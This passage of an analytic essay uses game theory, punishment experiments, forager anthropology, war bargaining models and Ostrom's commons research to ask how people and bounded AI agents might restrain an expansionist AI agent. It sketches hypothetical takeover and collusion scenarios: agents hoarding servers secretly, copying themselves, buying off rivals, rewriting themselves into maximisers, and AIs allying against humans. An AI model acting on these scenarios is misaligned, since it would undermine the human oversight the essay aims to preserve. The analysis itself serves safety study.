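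Someone has to act over losses that fall mostly on others. A *punisher* accepts a loss to harm rule-breakers, including those who did not harm it directly. Here, the punisher might be a company that spends $50,000 to trace the agent and get its owner to shut it down. If that prevents a second round of theft, the group saves $1 million, but the company's share of that is only $100.

### The contributor who never punishes

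The usual model of this problem is the *public goods game*. Each of *n* members can put an amount *c* into a common pot or keep it. The pot grows by a factor *r*, and all members share it equally, including those who put nothing in. For AI agents, contributing could mean keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, and defecting could mean exceeding it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, set out the version with punishment. Each punisher contributes, then pays γ for every defector in the group to make that defector lose β. Let *S* be a member's share of the pot, and let *j*<sub>P</sub> and *j*<sub>D</sub> be the numbers of punishers and defectors. The payoffs are:

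- Contributor who never punishes: *S* − *c*
- Punisher: *S* − *c* − γ*j*<sub>D</sub>
- Defector: *S* − β*j*<sub>P</sub>

A group of five has *c* = $10, *r* = 3, β = $6 and γ = $1. If one member defects, the other four put in $40 in total, which grows to $120 and gives each of the five a share of $24.

| The other four members | Defector earns | Contributor earns | Punisher earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
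| 2 contributors, 2 punishers | $12 | $14 | $13 |
| 3 contributors, 1 punisher | $18 | $14 | $13 |
| 4 contributors | $24 | $14 | – |

In the first row the defector earns least, so punishment is working. But the contributors earn $1 more than the punishers, because they get the same share of the pot and leave the fining to others. The gap is γ*j*<sub>D</sub>, so it exists whenever anybody defects. If a punisher notices the gap and stops punishing, the group moves to the second row, where the defector earns more than anyone. Members who copy the highest earner will then defect too, and the pot will shrink.

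An agent that thinks ahead is easier to deter. If it defects, it keeps $10 but gives up the $6 it would have received from the pot. It therefore gains only $4, so a single $6 fine is enough to make defection unprofitable.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe contributors who never punish as *second-order free-riders*, meaning that they obey the rules but leave the cost of punishing violators to others. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) write in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that standard analyses appear to show that such free-riders outcompete punishers, so that punishment alone can't sustain cooperation. They got more hopeful results from their own simulations, which let punishers act only some of the time and let defectors respond to a fine by contributing. Those contributions make the pot bigger, so the punisher gets some of its money back.

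### Punishing those who fail to punish

One solution is to fine the second-order free-riders as well. In the example, a contributor saves $1 by not punishing the defector. If even one punisher fines it $6 for that, it loses more than it saved. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that a strategy of punishing both defectors and non-punishers can be stable once it is common, provided that being punished is worse than obeying the rule and helping to enforce it.

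The words in brackets in the title are a warning that the rule meeting that condition need not be a good one. A group could enforce a rule that every member must double its computing power each year, or that nobody may help humans shut down another member, and anyone who refused would be worse off. Duelling survived in much this way, since a gentleman who declined a challenge risked being shunned, as did friends who stood by him. Collective policing can therefore restrain expansionist agents or protect them, depending on which rule became established first.

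The solution also leads to a regress, because someone has to punish the members who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd answer that the temptation to free-ride shrinks at every level. If defection is rare, members seldom have to punish it, and failures to punish are rarer still, so free-riding at the higher levels saves almost nothing. A slight tendency to copy the majority can then outweigh that small saving. This may hold for people, who do copy one another, but whether it holds for a given AI agent depends on how its developer trained it.

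### Acting only if enough others will

A lone punisher among defectors has the worst of it, since it must fine everybody and gets little back. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, avoid this by letting punishers count their allies first. Their model works in three steps:

1. Members who are willing to punish pay to send a signal. It costs enough that bluffers lose by sending it.
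2. Each member contributes or defects, knowing how many signals there were.
3. Punishers fine defectors if the number of other willing members reaches a threshold. Otherwise they do nothing, and have lost only the price of the signal.

The model also assumes that the total cost of punishing falls as more punishers join. With *m* punishers, each pays *k*/*m*², for a total of *k*/*m*. If lawsuits worked this way, a case that would cost one company $5 million would cost two companies $1.25 million each and four companies about $310,000 each. In the earlier example of ten companies that would each lose $3 million to a rival's agent, none would sue alone, but any two would gain by suing together.

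Second-order free-riders still appear in this model, but they don't drive the punishers out. In a group with exactly enough punishers, any punisher that quit would avoid its share of the burden but lose the whole benefit of cooperation. Punishers do better by quitting when a group has more of them than it needs, and their signaling achieves nothing when it has too few. The population settles at a mix of punishers and free-riders where these effects balance. In groups of 18 with a threshold of four punishers, members get about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could achieve.

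Getting punishment started is harder. If groups form at random, a population without punishers stays that way, because a rare punisher is nearly always the only one in its group. Punishers can spread from rarity if similar individuals meet slightly more often than chance (the model uses 0.07, a rough estimate of relatedness in foraging bands) and a contribution produces four times as much benefit as the contributor gives up. They can't if it produces only twice as much. AI agents might easily meet the first condition, since copies of one model share their dispositions far more closely than members of a foraging band do, but an expansionist agent's copies would find one another just as easily.

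Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume that punishing does less harm to each punisher as more join in, because a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of them. This is the weak point for present purposes, since a powerful agent might hurt several punishers or pick on the first one to signal willingness to punish. The title of a later book chapter, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), states its conclusion. Wolff is a little less pessimistic in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, finding that when targets can hit back and new strategies keep appearing, punishment can raise the level of cooperation but can't make full cooperation stable.

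### Paying for enforcement in advance

Groups can also hire someone to punish defectors. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares *peer punishment*, where members fine defectors themselves after the fact, with *pool punishment*, where members pay into an enforcement fund before anyone knows who will defect. The paper likens pool punishment to paying for a police force.

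The fund is wasteful when everyone behaves. With the paper's main numbers, once defection has stopped, each member earns 2 under peer punishment, because there is nobody left to fine, but only 1.3 under pool punishment, because it still pays 0.7 into the fund. However, the fund exposes second-order free-riders, because anyone can see who hasn't paid. Under peer punishment, a member who would never punish looks the same as a punisher until someone defects, so such members can multiply unnoticed, as Doves do among Retaliators.

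The outcome depends on whether the enforcer also fines people who don't pay for enforcement. If it does, pool punishers take over almost completely, although average income falls. Otherwise, they make up only a seventh of the population in the long run, and peer punishers beat them easily. Security that people pay for in advance is also quicker, because nobody has to collect money while the agent is growing.

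Both kinds of punishment also require that members be free to stay out of the joint enterprise and earn a modest income alone. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, explain why opting out lets rare punishers spread. When everyone in the joint enterprise defects, it produces nothing, so loners who opt out do better and replace the defectors. Once defectors are scarce, small groups of contributors can form and punishers have few people to fine. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, defectors take over permanently if participation is compulsory.

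This is a problem for policing AI agents, because nobody can opt out of the harm an expansionist agent causes. A company that declines to join a shared computing project can still be harmed by the agent, so punishers can't become common the way they did in the model. A government could still set up the fund by law, which the model leaves out. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* finds that groups can adopt costly enforcement by voting, but that this enforcement is at risk when the body making the decision doesn't match the scale of the public good. A national parliament that pays to police an agent operating in 50 countries has this mismatch.

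### When punishers outnumber the free-riders

In a July 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues let the growth factor *r* depend in any way on how many members contribute and how many punish. They then ask which strategy is most common over a very long time, assuming that payoffs influence copying only weakly and that new strategies rarely appear.

Only two values of *r* matter, the one for a group of only contributors and the one for a group of only punishers. Returns in mixed groups cancel out. If the two values are equal, punishers are always more common than contributors who don't punish, provided that a fine reduces its target's payoff more than the punisher's.

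With the payoffs from the worked example and a population of 100, the formulas make punishers more common than defectors when *r* exceeds about 1.7. Contributors who never punish, the second-order free-riders, outnumber defectors only when *r* exceeds about 3.5. At *r* = 3, punishers are therefore the most common, followed by defectors and then second-order free-riders, the opposite of what the $14 and $13 payoffs in the table would suggest.

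The explanation is that the model assumes new strategies are rare, so the population almost never contains all three types at once. Contributors have their $1 advantage only when it does. When only contributors and punishers are present, they earn the same because there is nobody to fine. When defectors arrive, punishers resist them better than contributors do. Developers release new AI agents all the time, so the assumption fits AI agents badly, and the table is probably the better guide.

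Another finding, that a high return in groups of punishers can make up for a high cost of punishing, may apply better to AI agents. For instance, if companies that police agents together also share warnings about software flaws, the benefit of fixing those flaws could cover the cost of policing.

### Experiments with fines

In the models, strategies spread by success. People also punish out of anger, and experiments show that they will pay to do it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known one in 2002, with 240 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 money units per round, and for every unit a student contributed, each member of the group received 0.4 units. In some rounds, students could then give up one unit to take three from another member. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain from the target's better behaviour later.

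About 84% of the students punished at least once. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that contributions rose from round to round when punishment was available and fell when it wasn't. This is clear evidence that people will pay to benefit strangers, though punishing cost only a few coins and the target couldn't retaliate.

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) gave targets that chance. They had 104 people play in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate (pay 1 so the partner gained 2 or 3), defect (take 1 from the partner) or, in some sessions, punish (pay 1 so the partner lost 4).

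| | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating gives the partner 2 | 21% | 52% |
| Cooperating gives the partner 3 | 43% | 60% |

Punishment raised cooperation in both versions but left average earnings about the same, because fines wiped out the gains from cooperation. The people who punished most tended to earn least. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. They responded to defection by defecting, while the low earners responded by punishing and were often punished in return.

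That result is discouraging for punishers but less relevant than it looks. With only two players, a victim can withhold cooperation from the defector alone, whereas in a group of 50, withholding a contribution also hurts the 48 others. The players were also avenging their own losses, so the experiment bears more on retaliation than on punishing for others. The experiment was short too, and Sigmund and colleagues point out that with enough rounds, cooperation becomes common and peer punishment costs almost nothing, as long as nobody punishes contributors.

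That last condition often fails. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a version of the Fehr and Gächter game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment again removed three. Students in every city punished low contributors, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, sometimes just as harshly.

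With punishment available, students in the most cooperative city contributed 90% of their tokens on average, and those in the least cooperative contributed 29%. In cities where students punished contributors more, fines were less effective at getting low contributors to give more (correlation across the 16 cities: −0.87). *Anti-social Punishment*, an online summary of the study, lists seven cities where the option to punish had no effect on contributions: Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh and Samara.

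Revenge explains part of this. Students who had been fined in one round were more likely to fine contributors in the next, presumably because contributors were the most likely to have fined them. Punishment of contributors was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. Data from sixteen groups of students can't establish what causes this pattern, but they do show that people with the power to punish don't reliably use it on the right targets. An expansionist agent that could impose fines could also use them against its critics.

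### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that these experiments show only that people will pay to punish when an experimenter makes it cheap, safe and anonymous. In his view, they do not establish that real groups keep cooperating because individuals make sacrifices to punish offenders. Guala searched the anthropological literature on small societies without police and found few cases of individuals sacrificing much to punish on the group's behalf. People there mostly gossip about, mock and avoid the offender, which requires little sacrifice, and they usually act together when they do something harsher.

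In *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied that field studies in societies without formal courts show that discipline is essential and often burdensome for those who impose it. One of the colleagues, Sarah Mathew, had studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid their neighbours for cattle in parties of several hundred. If a warrior deserts or shows cowardice, men of his own age group may beat him after the community has discussed the case.

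Both sides describe punishment that is collective and follows talk, but they disagree about how much it burdens the punishers once they share it. If Guala is right, opposition to an AI agent will be common where it takes only a complaint and rare where one company must risk a lawsuit alone. The Turkana case doesn't contradict that, because a large age group punishes one man for deserting.

### Foragers who restrain would-be chiefs

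Most of this evidence is about people who contribute too little, but an expansionist agent is more like someone who tries to take charge. The closest human parallel comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who asked why many mobile foragers have no chiefs, even though some people everywhere like to dominate others. In a 1993 article surveying 48 small societies, he argued that ordinary members deliberately keep it that way by forming a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which they jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

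The methods run from mild to lethal. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people complain about how thin a successful hunter's kill is, to keep him from thinking of himself as a big man. If a man gives orders, others laugh at him or ignore him. If he persists, the band may move away at night without him. As a last resort, they kill him. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung, recorded the death of a man who had killed several people. After the first attackers had wounded him, the other men shot him with poisoned arrows, and when he was dead the women and men stabbed the body with spears.

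That ending makes sense as a way to share the burden of punishing, because if everyone takes part, no one person bears the danger or the blame. Boehm also describes groups that ask a close relative of the offender to kill him, because the family that would otherwise seek revenge has then done the killing itself. The milder steps require almost nothing from the punishers, and mockery also shows each person how many others agree. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles cite the 1993 article among their evidence that real punishers coordinate by gossip and act only when most of the group considers the punishment legitimate.

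The foragers have advantages that people facing an AI agent may lack. A band has a few dozen members who live in plain view of one another, so no one can boss the others about in secret. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and the weakest adult can kill him with a poisoned arrow, so no one becomes too strong for the group to stop. An AI agent, however, can gather money and servers before it gives anyone an order, and it can leave copies of itself elsewhere.

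Boehm's critics question how much the policing achieves. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten agreed that foragers resist domination, but they thought individuals did so separately, whereas Boehm thought the group ruled over its leaders. If they are right, this resistance is closer to retaliation, which fails when the harm is divided among many people who each lose little. Others doubt that forager societies were typically so equal. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that human societies before farming probably varied a great deal, and that the mobile bands anthropologists have studied are a poor guide to all of them. Even where men were equals, they often had authority over women.

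The most damaging objection to the penalty argument is that ridicule and weapons may preserve equality mainly where people can accumulate little wealth. In the early 1980s, before Boehm's article, James Woodburn had linked equality to economies in which people eat what they find within days. A man who cannot store meat cannot use it to buy followers, and anyone who dislikes him can leave and hunt elsewhere. On the Pacific coast of North America, where foragers could dry and store large salmon catches, there were hereditary chiefs who owned slaves, even though people there could gossip and use weapons as well as the !Kung could. Boehm could answer that equality among mobile foragers still takes effort, as the mockery and the killings show. But if wealth weakens these penalties, they offer less hope against an agent that can accumulate servers and money without limit.

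## Whether an agent with satiable goals has reason to resist

The foragers who mocked would-be chiefs mostly wanted to be left alone. An AI agent with a bounded goal might likewise oppose an expansionist that could take the servers or budget it needs. If enough agents are in this position, they could do some of the policing that people are too slow to do themselves. But because such an agent wants little, it may not have much reason to resist.

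### Four bounded agents

Imagine that four agents notice an expansionist growing.

- An *easily satisfied archivist* needs ten servers to store a library's records, and is content once it is 90% sure of still having them next year. If the expansionist raises the risk of losing them to 30%, the archivist has reason to act until the risk is back down to 10%, and no reason to do more.
- A *cautious archivist* has the same job but wants the highest possible chance of keeping its ten servers. It would spend whatever it can spare on restraining the expansionist, however small the risk.
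- A *tax agent* has to file a return within three days, and nothing after that matters to it. If there is a 2% chance each month that the expansionist takes its computers, the chance of that happening in time to matter is about 0.2%.
- A *translation agent* cares only about finishing one company's manuals, however long that takes. It would resist an expansionist that took its computers, ignore one that took a hospital's, and help one that offered it faster machines.

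Agents that book flights or fix bugs resemble the tax and translation agents more than the archivists. A short horizon and a narrow task make an agent safer to deploy because they give it little reason to grab anything, but they also give it little reason to stop others from doing so. A developer could get round this by making policing the agent's task, but would have to want the policing enough to pay for it.

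### What a spare unit is worth

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of computing power and prefers a better chance of keeping them to a worse one. There is a 30% chance that an expansionist will leave it with nothing, and the agent can give up 1 unit to reduce that chance.

If the agent holds 14 units, giving up one leaves it with 13, which is still more than it needs. It loses nothing it values, so giving up the unit is worthwhile if doing so reduces the risk at all.

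If the agent holds exactly 10 units, and each missing unit means achieving a tenth less of its goal, doing nothing leaves it with 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average. Giving up one unit to reduce the risk by *d* leaves it with (0.7 + *d*) × 9, which is more than 7 only if *d* exceeds about 7.8 percentage points.

An agent with an open-ended goal that values every unit equally and holds 14 can expect 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 if it does nothing and (0.7 + *d*) × 13 if it pays. It needs a reduction of about 5.4 points. The differences grow when restraining the expansionist takes more than 1 unit:

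| Agent | Reduction needed to justify paying 1 unit | Reduction needed to justify paying 4 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs 10, holds 14 | Any | Any |
| Needs 10, holds 10, partial success counts | 7.8 points | Not worth it even if the risk falls to zero |
| Needs 10, holds 10, anything less is failure | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| Open-ended, holds 14 | 5.4 points | 28 points |
| Open-ended, holds 100 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |

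A satiable agent with a surplus gives up little by enforcing because it has no better use for its spare units. An open-ended agent could use them to grow. If the agent with 14 units could invest one and get 3 back, it would spend that unit on enforcement only if doing so cut the risk by more than 16 points. The last row shows that wealth also makes enforcement a small sacrifice, so being satiable matters most for agents that are fairly small.

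The weak point is the source of the surplus. An agent that stops acquiring at 10 units ends up in the second or third row. It reaches the first row only if its owner gave it more than it needed or it built up a reserve, and an agent building a reserve looks much like an expansionist.

A single agent's contribution may also achieve almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 agents hold 14 units of computing power each, and the risk to all of them would fall from 30% to 10% if every agent contributed. Each contribution then reduces the risk by 0.02 percentage points. That is far too little to make contributing worthwhile for an open-ended agent, but enough for a satiable agent with units to spare. However, if the expansionist targets contributors and raises their risk by 0.1 points, the satiable agent also does better by not contributing. As in the volunteer's dilemma, it would rather others acted, but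 it holds back to avoid danger, not to save computing power.

An agent may have even less reason to contribute if the effort needs a minimum number of participants. If it needs 400, one agent's contribution matters only when exactly 399 others contribute. The chance of that is at most about 2.6%, when each of the others contributes with a probability of 40%. If each contributes with a probability of 50%, the chance is practically zero, because the effort will almost certainly succeed anyway.

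Copying could help here, because a developer that sets one policy for all 1,000 copies of a model is deciding about the whole 20 points. The copies are also deciding about the whole 20 points if they recognise that they will all choose alike.

### Buying off satiable agents

An expansionist could offer each of these agents the 10 units it needs in return for staying out of the way. Satisfying 1,000 of them would take 10,000 units, or 1% of the resources of an expansionist that expects to end up with a million. An opponent with open-ended goals would hold out for more.

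For states, conceding is often sensible. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) begins with two sides that know everything about each other and whose strength isn't changing. Suppose the dissatisfied side would win a war 60% of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting would give it 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the total on average, so an offer of 48% is enough to satisfy it. The other side then keeps 52%, compared with an average of 32% from war. The side that concedes keeps what the war would have destroyed, however large the concession has to be.

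This changes when one side is growing, because it will have to keep its promise after it has become stronger. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this a *commitment problem*. A declining state may attack even if it never expects the rising state to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In Powell's version, if *L* is the share that war destroys and *G* is the coming rise in the other side's chance of winning, a patient state fights now when

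*G* × (1 − *L*) > *L*.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

The states in these models always want more, but the problem also affects satiable agents. Suppose an agent that needs 10 units has a 50% chance of defeating the expansionist today and will have a 5% chance next year. Ignoring the losses from fighting, it can expect 5 units if it fights now. The expansionist promises it 10 units permanently. But by next year the agent could expect only 0.5 units from fighting, so the expansionist could take back the other 9.5 without provoking a fight. An agent whose goal lasts for many years should therefore fight now, while the tax agent should take the offer because it will finish its tax return before the expansionist breaks its promise.

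In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

A rising party can make its promises more believable by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon uses this idea to explain an old diplomatic custom in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. Similarly, an expansionist agent might let its opponents control part of its power supply. Reputation could also help, but only while the expansionist needed other agents to stay out. During that time, cheating one agent out of 10 units would be foolish if 999 others were watching.

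The commitment problem gives an agent reason to resist sudden growth but not gradual growth. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the rising side slightly stronger. The weaker side never fights, because each new demand is one it is just willing to accept. War requires a jump in strength, and Powell finds that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, it takes a jump of 25 points to make war certain. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising side also has reason to keep the peace, because in Fearon's and Powell's models it gains strength by waiting. A patient expansionist would therefore be generous and peaceful while it was growing, which is when others could still stop it.

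Powell gives one more reason to fight, which doesn't depend on growth. Guarding against a threat forever can take more resources than removing it. An agent that holds 14 units, needs 10 and spends 1 a year on defence uses up its surplus in four years. If it could get the expansionist shut down for 3 units, it would do better to spend them at once. A satiable agent can therefore have reason to be aggressive.

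### When enough is never safe enough

The cautious archivist might become an expansionist too, like Carlsmith's AI that conquers the planet to be extra sure of one paperclip. Suppose each set of ten servers has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. A second set cuts the chance of losing the records from 10% to 1%, a third cuts it to 0.1%, and every further set cuts it by another factor of ten.

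A small penalty can stop the archivist, as it could stop that AI. If each extra set carries a 1% chance of provoking people to shut the archivist down, the second set is worth buying but the third is not. The penalty works less well if the archivist can buy servers in secret, or if the people who might shut it down are the main threat to the records, because getting rid of them might then make the records much safer.

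The easily satisfied archivist looks safer because it is a *satisficer*, an agent that settles for any option that is good enough, while a *maximiser* takes the best option it can find. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this difference may not last if the agent can rewrite itself. Turning itself into a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target, because a maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure.

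A commenter on the essay illustrates this with a game show. An agent that wants at least 9 paperclips on average faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

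Other commenters objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. That is true of the archivist in a quiet year, but not when an expansionist has pushed its chance of success below 90%. Another worry was that a satisficer might build a maximising helper and leave it running after the job was done. One commenter suggested a goal that the agent can also fail by getting too much, such as having more than 8 paperclips but fewer than 11. An agent with that goal would not want to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would probably overshoot.

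Armstrong briefly mentions one exception, when other agents "penalise you specifically for being a maximiser". In the game show, even a small chance that the host would disqualify maximisers would bring the expected prize below 9, so rewriting would no longer meet the target. The penalty argument relies on this exception, but it works only if the host can recognise a maximiser.

A related dispute concerns *homeostatic* agents, which have several drives that, like thirst, switch on when something runs low and off when there is enough again. Their defenders expect these agents to do well because others can trust them. A homeostatic agent might betray a partner who stood between it and water, but the partner can predict that. A maximiser might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for 0.01% more paperclips. The defenders also ask why an agent that works both to survive and to fulfil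 some limitless goal should outlast one that works only to survive.

Critics respond that if a homeostatic agent also tries to prevent future shortages, it is really a maximiser, and if it doesn't, it is too short-sighted to be powerful. They add that an enemy could exploit its predictable drives, for example by tampering with the signals it uses to detect shortages. And a maximiser could imitate a homeostatic agent fairly easily, since it would have to act differently only when a rare opportunity came up.

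The dilemma overlooks an agent that acts when it forecasts a serious shortage and stops once the forecast is acceptable. The easily satisfied archivist behaves this way, so it would oppose a threat before losing its servers but wouldn't try to eliminate every risk. The objection about exploitation is harder to answer, because an expansionist that knew the archivist accepted a 10% risk could keep the apparent risk at 9%. Maximisers can be fooled too, but they don't announce in advance how much danger they will tolerate.

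### When defence looks like expansion

Even if every agent is satiable, their attempts to protect themselves may bring them into conflict. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem international relations scholars call the *security dilemma*. The best-known treatment is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. According to the later *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis showed how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and war.

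Two archivists have compatible goals if each needs ten servers and there are 100. Suppose one buys 40 extra servers as a reserve, along with software for breaking into an attacker's machines. The other sees an agent with five times the servers it needs and the means to take more, so it builds up its own reserve, which alarms the first.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defenders have the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Encryption and offline backups meet the second condition because they protect an agent's data without threatening anyone else's. Policing usually doesn't meet it, because an agent that can disable an expansionist's servers can also disable a neighbour's. Other agents therefore have most reason to fear those best equipped to punish an expansionist.

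A large advantage from striking first makes this worse. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Suppose an agent wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if it waits. A peaceful division can be stable only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be at least 40% of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have often caused wars, and thinks it more likely that they make other disputes harder to settle. Satiable agents should be less tempted to attack first because they have no use for each other's servers, but doing so would still remove a possible threat.

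Better information about goals would ease the security dilemma, which is usually blamed on uncertainty about what others want, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, both sides understand each other perfectly, and the weaker side still can't rely on the stronger side's promise.

### Which side bounded agents would take

Policing by AI agents would not protect people if the agents colluded against them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent this even if they trust none of the systems. Collusion is easiest when the participants are few, similar, free to communicate and in repeated contact, and when a few defectors would not ruin the scheme. Developers can make it harder by having many different systems propose, criticise and audit plans, with limited communication and no memory of earlier tasks.

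Having more systems makes a conspiracy more likely to be reported if the systems are different. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10% chance of reporting a conspiracy, the chance that nobody reports it is only 12%. If they are all copies that make the same choice, that chance is 90%.

Critics reply that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do it that nobody thought to block. Drexler answers that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding others that don't does not refute him. That is fair, but his argument mainly concerns systems that answer questions within an organisation that controls what they see. Agents that trade and negotiate over the internet for different owners can communicate freely, remember one another and deal with each other every day.

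*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs wouldn't need to like or resemble one another to conspire. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often. They share information, outbid the tribe and divide its land. On this view, people would be in the tribe's position, because AIs could exchange many offers in the time a person takes to make one.

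A commenter objected that colonial powers mostly competed with each other, and that some peoples did better than others partly because of which power they sided with. The commenter expected AIs that share some human values to form a coalition around those values, and the rest to form a looser alliance that would break up if it won. The essay and the commenter both rely on loose analogies, but the essay's point about speed doesn't depend on colonial history.

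Neither side says much about satiable agents, which have less to gain from a conspiracy. An agent that needs only ten servers has no reason to conspire for a share of the universe, or to attack its allies for theirs. A coalition of satiable agents should therefore hold together better, whether it forms to protect people or to oppose them.

Such an agent wants an ally that gives it a good chance of keeping what it has, so it might bandwagon with the likely winner. Suppose siding with the loser means losing everything, and the agent's own choice won't affect who wins. If both sides are equally likely to keep their promises, the agent should join whichever is more likely to win. But if people keep their promises to allies 90% of the time and the expansionist does so only half the time, the agent should side with people whenever their chance of winning is above about 36%.

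Being trustworthy can therefore partly make up for being weaker. Developers start with little advantage in trustworthiness, since they routinely retire old models when better ones come out. Being retired wouldn't affect the tax agent's goal, but an archivist's goal would still depend on who looked after the records.

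## Monitoring and graduated sanctions in shared resources

A farmer on a shared canal is a little like the archivist that needs ten servers, because a field needs only so much water. But in a dry week, a farmer can save a crop by taking water out of turn, and if enough farmers do this, those at the end of the canal get nothing. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will ruin a resource they hold in common. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the milk and bears only a small part of the damage, so every herder adds cows until the grass is gone.

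Many communities have avoided this outcome. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared pastures, forests and canals that local people had managed for centuries with fisheries and water projects where similar efforts had failed. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won a Nobel prize, found that the successful communities had very different rules but shared these eight features, which she called design principles:

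1. *Clear boundaries*: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. *Fitting rules*: limits on use suit local conditions and match what each user contributes.
3. *Collective choice*: most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. *Monitoring*: the users keep watch themselves, or the watchers answer to them.
5. *Graduated sanctions*: penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
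6. *Conflict resolution*: people can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. *Freedom to organise*: outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. *Nested layers*: in large systems, small groups with their own rules belong to bigger ones.

### Who watches the water

In 1435, 84 farmers met in a monastery in Valencia, in eastern Spain, to approve written rules for two canals. Water in Valencia's canals normally passes from farm to farm. When it arrives, a farmer opens a gate and takes as much as the crops need, as long as none goes to waste. Anyone who isn't ready has to wait for the next round.

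The person with the most reason to catch a cheat is therefore already at the canal. A farmer whose turn is ending would like more time, and the next in line would like to start early, so each deters the other from cheating without making a special trip. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol. They elect one of their own to run the canal and appoint the ditch-riders, and he can lose the job if he distributes the water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint can take it to a water court, which meets outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings and decides cases immediately, without lawyers.

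Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, shares its summer pastures. Under a rule from 1517, no villager may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. Checking this takes almost no extra work, because the herders have to count the cows anyway to work out how much cheese each family will get. The local official who fines violators keeps half the money. The fines are substantial, perhaps because violations are deliberate.

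Such rules reduce second-order free-riding, in which people obey but leave enforcement to others. Monitoring takes little effort, and it can earn the monitor water, a share of the fine or the neighbours' respect. Ostrom adds that some people will obey only if most others do, and monitoring lets them check whether the others are obeying.

### Why the first fine can be small

Records of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby community with a similar system and about 1,000 households. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. About two thirds of offenders appeared only once in a year's book.

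About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that the farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, or one recorded theft for every 125 opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have stolen at only about 3% of opportunities. The estimate is rough because a farmer whose fields are already wet has no reason to steal.

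Ostrom gives several reasons why a small first penalty can work, even if the fine is a few pennies and the crop is worth far more. The offender learns that people notice violations and that a repeat will damage his reputation. Everyone else hears about the case and can feel more confident that they aren't fools for obeying. A farmer who made an honest mistake, or who broke the rule once in desperation, pays little and has no reason for resentment. Heavy fines for such people could turn them against the arrangement.

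Penalties rise for people who keep breaking the rules. Most Japanese villages that shared mountain land hired patrolmen, who rode out every day in pairs. The mountain was open only on set days, so anyone they met there with a sickle on other days was plainly breaking the rules. For an occasional offence, a patrolman might quietly demand some cash and sake. A heavier penalty was for the village to keep the stolen harvest and make the offender pay to get his tools and horse back. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment.

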